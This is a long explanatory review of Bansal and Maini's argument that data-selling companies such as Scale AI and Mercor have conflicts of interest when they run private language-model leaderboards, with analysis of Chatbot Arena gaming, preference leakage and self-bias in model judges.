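# Pratyush Maini and Hritik Bansal on the risks of language-model evaluation by companies that sell training data

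## What did Bansal and Maini argue, and why were hidden tests introduced?

Large language models learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral, compare them by running them on sets of test questions, and customers and investors look at the scores. The questions were traditionally public, but by 2024 some organisations were keeping theirs hidden. One of these, Scale AI, also sold developers data for training their models. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) saw a potential conflict of interest in this double role and argued that it can skew model rankings even if everyone acts in good faith.

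### The piece and its authors

When Hritik Bansal and Pratyush Maini wrote their short blog post, Bansal was at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Maini was at Carnegie Mellon University and a start-up, DatologyAI. The post appeared on Maini's website on 27 November 2024. There is also a version on the preprint server arXiv, where they call it a paper instead of a blog post. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, accepted it for the blogpost track of its 2025 meeting. The organisers accepted 48 of 96 submissions after double-blind review, according to ICLR's *Announcing Accepted Blogposts*. Reviewers look mainly for clear exposition and new insight, according to ICLR's *Call for blog posts*, so acceptance is some evidence that the argument was worth publishing but weaker evidence that its one small experiment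 is sound.

Maini's second affiliation is relevant because the argument is about companies with a stake in training data. Maini is a founding member of DatologyAI, which launched offering "data curation as a service". Its software runs on a customer's own systems and works on the customer's collection of text or images. It removes junk and duplicates, selects the most useful material, generates synthetic examples and mixes the result into a training set. It also checks the collection for leaked test questions. AI Engineer's *AI training-data curation* describes the company as working on customers' data and not selling or sourcing data itself. DatologyAI is therefore in the data business, like Scale AI, but is not so much a direct rival, although generating synthetic examples makes that distinction somewhat less clear. Bansal and Maini give the affiliation in the byline but do not discuss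 it in the text.

### Public tests and their two faults

Their standard example of a public test is MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. An examiner gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and a new question with four possible answers. The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the examiner counts the most probable letter as its answer. The score is the percentage of questions the model gets right, and guessing yields 25%. In 2020 the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9%, compared with an estimated 89.8% for human experts.

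Hendrycks and colleagues published the MMLU questions and code, so anyone can rerun the test, look for mistakes in the answer key, check a developer's reported score, or train a model on the questions. Such training is one form of contamination, the first fault that Bansal and Maini find in public tests, in which test questions or close copies of them end up in a model's training data. This can happen unintentionally. Students gathered the MMLU questions by hand from free websites, including practice material for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. A developer that trains on a broad sweep of the web may pick up those original pages even if it filters out every copy of MMLU.

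Bansal and Maini call the second fault data bias. A developer can choose training material that resembles a test in format and subject matter, which raises the model's score more than its general ability, even if no test questions leak. Their example is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They write that models with good scores on the original do significantly worse on altered versions.

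One of the studies they cite for this came from Scale AI, the company they go on to criticise. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had annotators (people who write or judge material for language models) write new problems in the same style, without help from any model, rather than alter the old ones. A second group of annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded every problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 first drafts, 1,205 passed this and later checks, and these make up the GSM1k test.

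The comparison only works if the new problems are no harder than the old, and Zhang and colleagues tested this in three ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one and asked them to find the odd one out. People picked correctly 21.83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. They also had people solve as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. The average was 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new set may even be slightly easier. Finally, they tested two older language models, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which they say had not been trained on GSM8K, and found that the scores on the two sets hardly differed.

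Models scored up to about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that were more likely to generate the GSM8K problems tended to show larger drops (Spearman's r² = 0.36), which suggests that memorised questions were part of the cause, though other factors could account for much of it. The leading models of the time, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic whether or not it has seen the test. They point out that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family to show no sign of a drop, and it seems unlikely that Mistral removed test questions from the training data for that model alone.

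This is weaker support than Bansal and Maini's wording suggests, at least for the top-ranked models, which are the ones most people look up. Scale also had a commercial reason to show that public tests mislead, since it opened its own private rankings in the same month, with GSM1k as the mathematics test. Still, the checks look careful, and a company trying to exaggerate the problem would have been unlikely to report that the leading models did so well.

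A faulty public test can be repaired instead of hidden, and Maini has since worked on repair. According to dblp's *Pratyush Maini*, an entry in a computer-science bibliography, Maini is one of 31 authors of *DatBench* (2026), an openly released collection of tests for models that take in images as well as text. The DatologyAI team treats test design as a data curation problem, and filters and rewrites 33 existing datasets instead of starting afresh. The faults they found were large:

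- In one popular dataset, models could answer over 70% of the questions with the picture removed.
- In another, the team discarded 42% of the questions, because the recorded answer was wrong or the image too poor to settle it.
- When they turned multiple-choice questions about scientific diagrams into open ones, average accuracy fell from 77.56% to 40.53%.

However, they did not set out to fix contamination, and an open collection is as vulnerable to it as MMLU. The work also makes DatologyAI a data company that publishes tests, though outsiders can inspect every question in them.

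### Two kinds of private evaluator

The other response is to withhold the questions, creating a hidden test set that developers cannot download and train on. Bansal and Maini use a broader term, "private evaluator", for any organisation that tests models while hiding some or all of the process. They divide private evaluators into two kinds.

Their example of the first kind is Chatbot Arena, a website that the research group LMSYS ran. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the more helpful reply. LMSYS turned the votes into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess in which the gap between two players predicts how often one beats the other. In the standard form, the share of contests that model A should win against model B is

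1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean an even contest, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Bansal and Maini see three weaknesses in this design. Readers of the ranking know nothing about the voters, including their education. LMSYS has released some of the conversations, so developers can fine-tune models on them (train existing models further on a smaller, chosen set of examples). A dishonest voter can ask each model to identify itself, then vote for a favourite. However, LMSYS is mainly an evaluator and does not earn its income from training data.

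The second kind is data curators that run their own rankings. A data curator here is a company that produces and sells training data, often hiring experts to write or rate it. Scale AI is the main example. It opened its SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, on 29 May 2024. In the announcement, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI called itself a "third-party model evaluator" and said its private datasets "can't be gamed". It also said that experts wrote the questions from scratch, and that it vetted its evaluators through interviews and trial tasks with known answers.

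*Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, a news report on the launch, describes the four initial rankings, which covered coding, instruction following, Spanish and mathematics. Each test had roughly 1,000 examples, and Scale ranked 11 models from five developers. For every subject except mathematics, Scale compared models in pairs, giving each pair 50 prompts at a time. Annotators decided which reply was better and by how much, and Scale computed the ranking with a variant of Elo. The annotators' criteria, 16 for Spanish and 12 for instruction following, included style and usefulness as well as correctness. The mathematics ranking used GSM1k and counted right answers, so an annotator's taste can affect the other three rankings but has almost no effect on this one.

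Those 11 models are long out of date. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes how measuring the strongest systems now requires running hours-long expert tasks many times. In July 2025 Scale AI still described itself as one of the leading suppliers of training data for these models, and in April 2026 it was still publishing new benchmarks.

Bansal and Maini concede that the curators' rankings have three advantages. Two come from secrecy, since models are unlikely to have trained on unpublished questions, and developers find it difficult to tune a model to a test whose content and method they do not know. The third is that experts from varied backgrounds can write harder and more original questions than a web search turns up.

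To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a record of them. The organisers of a discussion session at ICLR in 2026 therefore went too far when they wrote that with private-only tests "contamination becomes impossible by design". Zhang and colleagues faced this risk with GSM1k. They believed that developers do not usually train on questions sent this way, but held back a few extra problems in case they were wrong. Scale, with some exceptions, restricted entry to SEAL for models whose developers might already have seen the questions.

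### The thesis

Bansal and Maini accept that hidden tests help against contamination. Their objection is to who runs them. It comes down to three claims about a data curator that also ranks models:

1. The curator has a financial incentive to design tests on which its paying customers do well.
2. The hidden questions may resemble, or even repeat, tasks in the training data that the curator has sold, so that a customer's model has in effect practised for the test.
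3. The same annotators may write the training answers and later judge the models, and they may then prefer a model that has learnt to answer as they do.

Only the first claim depends on anyone's motives. Annotators can favour a familiar style without noticing it, and a curator can reuse a type of question without meaning to help a customer. Bansal and Maini try to measure only the third claim, using a small simulation with two language models in place of the annotators.

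Maini and Bansal do not accuse Scale of publishing a biased ranking. Their first figure shows a curator that supplies training data on one side and ranks the resulting models on the other. The caption on Maini's site includes a note, absent from the ICLR version, that the leaderboard shown is only an illustration.

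## What can go wrong when one company sells training data and ranks models?

### The financial incentive

The argument about money concerns a data curator that sells training data to a developer and also ranks that developer's models. If a high rank is worth money to the developer and outsiders cannot inspect the test, the curator has a reason to favour its customer and a fair chance of getting away with it. It would not need to falsify any scores. Bansal and Maini have a milder worry, that a curator could design a test around what a customer's models already do well, just by choosing which subjects to cover and how heavily to weight each one.

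The premises are easy to support for Scale AI. Bansal and Maini show a screenshot listing OpenAI and Cohere as customers, and *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) adds Google and Meta. As evidence that rank matters, Bansal and Maini cite developers' public boasts about leads of only 5 to 20 Elo points. The last premise is true of any hidden test. This support establishes an incentive, but it does not show that the rankings were skewed. In one version of the piece, Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the SEAL rankings of the time.

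Scale could reply that it had no favourite because its customers were each other's rivals. Tilting the ranking towards one would have angered the others, and a ranking that nobody trusts is worth little. This defence is reasonable, but some customers were worth more to Scale than others. Google accounted for $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024, according to the business news site Verdict, which relayed a Reuters report. Concern for its reputation also restrains a company only if someone can catch it misbehaving, which is harder when the questions are secret.

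The defence also does not cover favouring customers as a group. If training on a curator's data raises every customer's score on the curator's test by about the same amount, the order among customers stays the same and none of them has cause to complain. But developers that bought their data elsewhere fall in the ranking. Bansal and Maini expect smaller companies to suffer most, since they cannot afford to become customers. Checking for this effect would require a list of who bought what, which Scale does not publish with its rankings.

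### How hidden questions can leak

A curator may well use the same experts, instructions and list of topics to write thousands of legal tasks for a customer and a few hundred for a test. Training on the customer's tasks then prepares a model for the test, even if the two sets share no questions. In that case, a developer that searched its training data for copies of the test questions would not find any.

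Scale has published something close to a demonstration of this problem. In April 2026, Scale Labs, the company's research arm, reported fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B, an openly available model, on 3,000 samples from Scale's own dataset of tool-use tasks. The model's scores then improved significantly on MCP Atlas, Scale's own benchmark of how well models operate external software. Good training data should raise scores, and the model may have become better at using tools. A tool-use test from another organisation would help to separate real skill from familiarity with Scale's way of writing tasks. It is unclear whether Scale sells this dataset.

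As an example, Bansal and Maini write that Google's developers fine-tuned the Gemma models on LMSYS chats to raise their Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site. *Gemma 2* (2024), the technical report by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind, supports only part of this. The team trained on prompts from a large public collection of LMSYS conversations, but it discarded the answers and mostly used new ones from a larger model. It says it chose the final mixture of data to make the models more helpful and less harmful, and it does not give Elo as a goal. The largest Gemma 2 model scored 1218 on the Arena, against 1206 for Meta's much larger Llama 3 70B, but the team did not report how the models would have scored without the LMSYS prompts. The report therefore establishes neither the motive nor the size of any boost.

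### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published much better evidence five months after Bansal and Maini's post. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, they examined about 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the Arena, and they acknowledge this.

A developer can keep any prompt sent to its own servers. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data this way and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. Old prompts are useful because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

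To measure the benefit, the team fine-tuned the same small model three times, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. They then tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For each prompt, GPT-4o chose between that version's answer and a Llama model's answer.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
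| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test, fell slightly. This is the clearest support for the claim that training on the kind of question an evaluator uses can raise a score without a matching rise in general ability. But MMLU would not register a real improvement in conversation. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly objected that ArenaHard uses a model as judge and no human votes, so the result does not show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard scores track Arena rankings very closely (a correlation of 98.6%), but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

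Their other main finding was that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model under assumed names and release only the best. Meta had 27 such versions on the Arena in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 between January and March.

Choosing the best of several scores produces an upward bias, because each score is partly luck. If a developer enters N versions with measured scores β̂₁ to β̂_N, drawn from the same distribution, then

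E[max(β̂₁, …, β̂_N)] > E[β̂_k]

for any single version k, provided that N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all. The size of the bias depends on how much they vary, and here the paper is inconsistent. In one place Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from 20. With normally distributed scores, the best of 10 should lie about 1.54 standard deviations above the average and the best of 20 about 1.87. The first figure therefore implies a standard deviation of roughly 65 points and the second roughly 27. LMArena complained that the team had picked the spread arbitrarily. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes come in.

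Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real Arena. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the gap was ordinary noise, as LMArena said, but a developer could still exploit it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena's estimate covers only the advantage a model gains by luck, which fades as new votes come in. If a company privately tests 27 versions that really differ in how much voters like them, the winner will keep its lead, and LMArena considers this how a benchmark should work. Llama 4 shows the difficulty with this. In April 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted a statement in which LMArena said that Meta's entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have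 made this clearer. LMArena added the downloadable version to the Arena separately. Willison was later disappointed by LMArena's response to Singh and colleagues, because it did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide the scores of all but one.

LMArena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere. But it promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

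The Llama 4 entry is a documented distortion, since readers of the ranking saw a score for a model they could not download. But the developer caused it, and the site's organisers do not sell training data, so the case is only indirect evidence about data curators. It does show that access to an evaluator is valuable and that developers will use it.

### Scale's rule on first exposure

Scale's hidden questions also pass through developers' servers, so Scale AI said in its 2024 announcement that a developer's models are normally eligible for a SEAL ranking only the first time any of them is given the questions. Scale makes exceptions for major launches when it thinks the risk is low, and lists those models in grey with a warning. Scale decides which launches qualify, and some of the developers seeking an exception may be its customers.

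The rule does not cover data that Scale sells. A model can be trained on thousands of similar tasks from Scale before it is first run on the test and still be eligible.

Scale addressed this gap for one newer ranking, which uses votes from its own network of contributors. In *Introducing SEAL Showdown*, Gu (2025) promised that Scale would not supply anyone with data from the previous 60 days that resembles the conversations behind the live ranking. The promise does restrict Scale's data business, and by making it Scale in effect admits that such sales could spoil a ranking. But Scale still seems free to sell older conversations, which would be of some use to buyers if its contributors repeat themselves as Arena visitors do.

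Scale Labs still stated the first-exposure rule on its main leaderboard page in October 2026, but does not appear to apply it everywhere. In early December, its legal reasoning ranking included 19 OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is probably because Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) released at least some of the questions in *Professional Reasoning Bench*, which makes a first-exposure rule pointless. Releasing questions also brings back the risk of contamination that hidden tests were meant to remove.

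In 2024 Scale also said it planned to have trusted outside organisations review its work. It names no such reviewer on the October 2026 page, and it is unclear whether a review took place.

### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025, it became much harder to argue that Scale had no favourite. According to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), Meta paid around $15 billion for 49% of the company, in non-voting shares. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to work on Meta's most ambitious AI research but stayed on Scale's board, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta therefore had a large financial interest in a company that ranks its models, and one of its senior AI staff helped oversee that company.

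Other customers started to leave, but apparently not because of the rankings. Press reports raised the concern that Meta might learn what its rivals were working on from the data they ordered. Reuters reported that Google, which had planned to spend about $200 million on Scale's data that year, would cut ties. Microsoft and xAI were reportedly pulling back as well. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company had begun winding down its work with Scale before the deal because it needed more specialised data than Scale could provide. With fewer of Meta's rivals as customers, fewer companies would have the leverage to object if Scale favoured Meta.

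Meta has since become a much stronger competitor on these rankings. In April, it launched the first model from its new research unit (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). On Scale Labs' October page, Muse models led five of the 17 rankings that named a leader, and they filled all three displayed places in each of the rankings for finance, law and support for people in distress. Anthropic's models also led five rankings, OpenAI's four and Google's three.

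This is what favouritism might look like, but it is also what a good family of models looks like. Some details point away from favouritism:

- In the legal ranking, Muse Spark 1.3 was first with 61.2, but Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick was last with 24.8. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, does the marking, using checklists that experts wrote.
- In Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether a model asks for help when it lacks information, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 77.3. The margin of error is over four points, so this is close to a tie.
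- Muse models also do well elsewhere. In Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, rankings from a rival data company, Muse Wonder 1.0 was joint second in November 2026 on a test of legal work.

Mercor had also run one of Scale's own public tests, which asks questions about large codebases. Meta's Muse Wonder came first in Mercor's run with 56.5%, whereas no Meta model was in the top three on Scale's version in October. The comparison is rough because the two companies ran the test differently and Scale may not have tried the same model. Still, if Scale were inflating Meta's scores, one would expect Meta's models to rank higher on Scale's version than on Mercor's.

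The legal ranking strangely places some newer models below older ones. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 43.1, below the much older GPT-5 at 49.0, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored below Claude Fable 5. The test may reward something other than general ability, such as a particular way of laying out an answer, which Meta's models may happen to share. Training data could be one cause, but no published evidence confirms this or rules it out.

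Scale does not mention Meta's stake on its main leaderboard page or on the pages for the legal ranking and HiL-Bench, so readers of the rankings have to learn of this well-documented conflict of interest elsewhere. There is no documented distortion in Meta's favour.

### Mercor and FrontierMath

Mercor, one of the companies to which OpenAI reportedly moved work, fits Bansal and Maini's description even more closely. It finds experts to produce training data and says that the "top 5 AI labs", which it doesn't name, use it. It also ranks those labs' models on its APEX tests of professional work. Below the rankings, Mercor says it "licenses off-the-shelf datasets built by the same expert network", with more than 50,000 tasks in over 30 fields. Mercor is open about this connection, although it presents it as a selling point.

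Mercor is less clear about what it keeps secret. In *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which covers 480 long tasks in banking, consulting and law, the company first says that the entire dataset is openly available, then says that the full set of tasks stays private so that developers cannot train on it. This matters because outsiders would need the test questions to look for overlap with the licensed data.

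Hidden tasks written by a company that also sells training data can change which model ranks first. On the public version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 95.4% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6%. On Mercor's extension, which has 100 tasks of its own, the order reversed, with Sol scoring 67.7% and Sonnet 73.0%. A reader of the ranking cannot tell whether the public questions had leaked and the new ones gave a truer picture, the new tasks were just different, or one model had trained on more of Mercor's data.

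Mercor also built an engineering test in partnership with Google, whose models it then ranked. Google's best entry came fourth, with 40.6% against 48.3% for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, so any advantage the partnership may have given Google was not enough to put it first.

A conflict of interest can also arise without any sale of training data. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult and mostly unpublished mathematics problems created by the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI had access to most of the problems, while its rivals did not. This advantage in access is documented, but it does not establish that OpenAI trained on the problems or that its scores were inflated.

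## Does an evaluator favour models trained on its own answers?

In Bansal and Maini's simulation of annotator bias, OpenAI's GPT-4o stood in for the annotators of a fictional Company Alpha, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet stood in for those of Company Beta. The models had almost the same Elo rating on Chatbot Arena at the time, which Bansal and Maini took to mean that the two teams of "experts" were about equally competent.

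The two stand-ins, GPT-4o and Claude, answered the same 10,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection. Bansal and Maini fine-tuned one copy of a Mistral model on GPT-4o's answers (Model A) and another on Claude's (Model B). Both copies then answered 805 queries from AlpacaEval, a separate test set, and GPT-4o and Claude each picked the better answer to every one.

| Judge | Votes for Model A | Votes for Model B | Elo of Model A | Elo of Model B |
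|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 407 (50.7%) | 396 (49.3%) | 1003 | 996 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 314 (39.1%) | 489 (60.9%) | 959 | 1040 |

They summarised the votes in a self-bias score. For GPT-4o and Model A it is

100 × (GPT-4o's votes for A − Claude's votes for A) / (GPT-4o's votes for A + Claude's votes for A),

which comes to 93/721, or 12.90%. The same calculation for Claude and Model B gives 93/885, or 10.51%. Bansal and Maini conclude that both judges are biased, and that the difference between the scores may reflect how strongly each favours its own outputs.

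### What the votes can show

The second conclusion is wrong. Both judges cast 803 votes, and every vote Claude did not give to Model A went to Model B, so the two numerators must be equal. The scores differ only because Model A received 721 votes in total and Model B received 885. The model with fewer votes always produces the higher score, whichever judge is more biased.

The first conclusion is also weakly supported. GPT-4o's split is only about 0.4 standard errors from even, so its votes alone don't show a preference for either model. Claude's split is about 6 standard errors from even, far too much for chance, but Claude may have voted for Model B because that model was better.

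A neutral judge would have helped to settle this. If such a judge had given Model A a share q of the votes, GPT-4o's bias towards Model A would be 50.7% − q, and Claude's bias towards Model B would be q − 39.1%. These add up to 11.6 percentage points whatever q is, but without knowing q we can't tell how much of the bias was each judge's. Nearly all of it was Claude's if the two models were about equally good, and all of it was GPT-4o's if Model B deserved the 60.9% that Claude gave it.

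Even the total may not all be due to bias. A judge that often can't tell two answers apart will split its votes about evenly, so the votes could look the same if Model B was better and GPT-4o was worse at telling the answers apart.

The order of the answers could matter too. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs of answers, in both orders, to judges from four families of openly available models. Changing the order changed the judges' choice of winner 55.4% of the time, mostly because some judges tended to choose whichever answer came first. Bansal and Maini do not say how they ordered the answers. If Model A's answer always came first, some of the 11.6 points could come from differences in how strongly the judges favour one position. GPT-4o and Claude were probably less affected by order than the models Awuni and colleagues tested, but the effect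 is easy to check and report.

### Where the 44 Elo points come from

With only two models, the vote shares determine the Elo gap. Rearranging the standard formula gives

gap = 400 × log₁₀(winner's votes / loser's votes).

GPT-4o's votes therefore put Model A ahead by about 5 points, and Claude's put Model B ahead by about 77. The gaps in the published ratings are slightly larger, at 7 and 81 points. This may be because Bansal and Maini updated the ratings after every contest, which would make the result depend slightly on the order of the contests. The differences are well within the margin of error, which is about 25 points either way with 803 votes.

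Bansal and Maini write that an Elo difference of 44 earns significant bragging rights. The 44 is how much each model's rating changes when the judge changes. Model A falls from 1003 to 959, and Model B rises from 996 to 1040. But developers boast about a lead over another model under the same judge, and here that lead swings by 88 points, from 7 in Model A's favour to 81 in Model B's. If both judges were equally biased, each would contribute half of the swing, so 44 is a reasonable guess at the effect of one biased judge, but we can't test from this data whether the biases were equal.

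Their broader point about rankings holds. A model that leads by 20 points wins only 52.9% of contests, so a bias of a few percentage points is enough to reorder closely matched models.

### How mild was the test?

Bansal and Maini call this the "mildest" form of bias, because neither company gives its customers any question templates, tasks or answer styles from its test. That is fair with respect to leaked questions, but the simulation is about overlap between annotators. That overlap is close to the most extreme possible, because one annotator wrote all of a company's training answers and then gave all of its verdicts.

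A real data curator spreads this work over many people, and perhaps only some of them do both jobs. Even at Mercor, which uses one network of experts for its datasets and its tests, one person's habits are unlikely to shape all of them. Customers also usually mix the data they buy with data from elsewhere.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, ran a larger experiment of the same kind. Preference leakage is their name for the inflated scores a judge gives because it is related to the model that wrote the training data. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned two smaller "student" models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the students in pairs on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts. The team later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

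Let W(i, j) be the share of votes that judge j gives to the student of model i. Their preference leakage score, slightly simplified, is

½ × [(W(i,i) − W(i,j)) / (W(i,i) + W(i,j)) + (W(j,j) − W(j,i)) / (W(j,j) + W(j,i))].

This is the average of the two self-bias scores that Bansal and Maini calculated, so the results are directly comparable. Bansal and Maini's votes give 11.7%. The table shows Li and colleagues' scores, averaged over the two tests.

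| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The combination of GPT-4o and Claude with Mistral students closely matches the simulation, and its score on AlpacaEval 2.0 alone was 8.6%. Bansal and Maini's figure therefore looks about right as a measure of how much these two judges disagree.

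The pairing of GPT-4o and Gemini is better evidence of bias. On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the votes, and Gemini gave its own 63.2%. If one judge were only worse at telling good answers from bad, its votes would be closer to an even split, but it would not prefer the other student. At least one of these judges must therefore have been biased towards its own student.

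The scores near zero are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini was the most biased judge and Llama the least when compared with these human judgments, so Llama may have little preference for its own students. However, the score measures only disagreement between two judges. If GPT-4o and Llama like the same style, both could overrate the same student and still score zero. Two data curators with similar annotators could likewise confirm each other's rankings while both disagreed with the public.

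The team then varied the conditions, mostly using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

- **Relatedness.** The score was 23.6% when the same model wrote the answers and judged. It fell to 8.9% with a judge from the same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo in place of GPT-4o, and to 2.8% with a more distant relative such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.
- **Training method.** When the models only chose the better of two answers for the student to learn from, instead of writing answers, the score was 5.2%. When the student saw four sample answers but had no training on them, it was −2.7%.
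- **Share of the data.** Mixing in human-written answers, or answers from many other models, lowered the score roughly in proportion. There was no clear threshold below which the effect disappeared.

If this carries over to people, the risk of bias is greater for a curator whose experts write example answers than for one whose experts only choose between answers. Buying from several curators would reduce the bias but not remove it.

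Judges do not seem to need to recognise their students' answers to favour them. Asked which of two answers came from its student, GPT-4o was right 52.0% of the time, Gemini 44.2% and Llama 29.8%, so none did clearly better than chance. But a small classifier that Li and colleagues trained could tell the three sets of students apart 82.4% of the time, so something in the text does identify the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove distinctive style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The effect was weakest for questions with definite answers, such as those in mathematics.

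Correcting for the bias proved difficult. Li and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already judged, with one answer in each pair coming from a model trained on GPT-4's answers. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. The gap was 18.3 points when GPT-4 was told to be impartial and 15.6 when it was asked to reason step by step. Only one method worked well. It estimated the bias on similar held-out examples and adjusted GPT-4's verdicts to compensate, which reduced the gap to 7.3 points. This test is also some of the best evidence that the bias is real, because it compares GPT-4's verdicts with people's rather than another model's.

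### Separating bias from quality

Related research examines whether models favour their own answers, rather than those of models trained on their output. Several recent studies have found that much of this apparent preference comes from flawed measurement.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a panel of three unrelated models to estimate the real difference in quality, which the simulation does not do. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while its opponent, Llama-3.1-70B, gave them 50.0%. Bansal and Maini's method would count this as self-bias, but the panel gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen had, if anything, undervalued them. The panel is a useful but imperfect check, since it is also made of models and agreed with human verdicts on 74 of 100 samples.

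*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) examines questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior. It compares how often the judge voted for that answer with how often it voted for another model's equally bad answer. If the judge votes for bad answers only because the question is difficult, the two rates should be about the same. Across 37,448 comparisons, difficulty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Some self-preference remained, especially among the Qwen models.

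*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no self-preference after controlling for quality and excluding two of the ten judges, whose ratings were inflated and barely differed between good and bad work.

Other careful studies still find an effect. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) measured quality by the average rating of three trained people and, according to Awuni and colleagues, found that judges favour their own family of models. Awuni and colleagues found the same in their own experiment, although no judge saw its own answers. They kept the candidate fixed and compared judges, as Bansal and Maini's formula does. Each family's models received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in the same family than from other judges. The effect did not shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on a subset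 of the answers.

Judges may have this preference partly because the text is familiar. On average, they assigned each word or word fragment about twice the probability when the text came from their own model family. Adjusting for this reduced the measured preference by 61%. That doesn't establish the cause, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that removing a distinctive style reduces the preference even though judges can't identify the models trained on their answers.

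It seems likely that model judges really are biased towards related models, often by several percentage points, and that cruder methods exaggerate this bias. It is less clear how biased today's much stronger models are. Chen and colleagues found far less self-preference in larger models, with scores of 41.7% for the smallest Qwen model and 2.1% for a 14-billion-parameter one. But after Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, larger Qwen models showed more self-preference than smaller ones on some tests.

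### Do human annotators behave the same way?

The simulation applies to people only if a model picks up the habits of the people who wrote its training data and those people reward the same habits when they judge answers.

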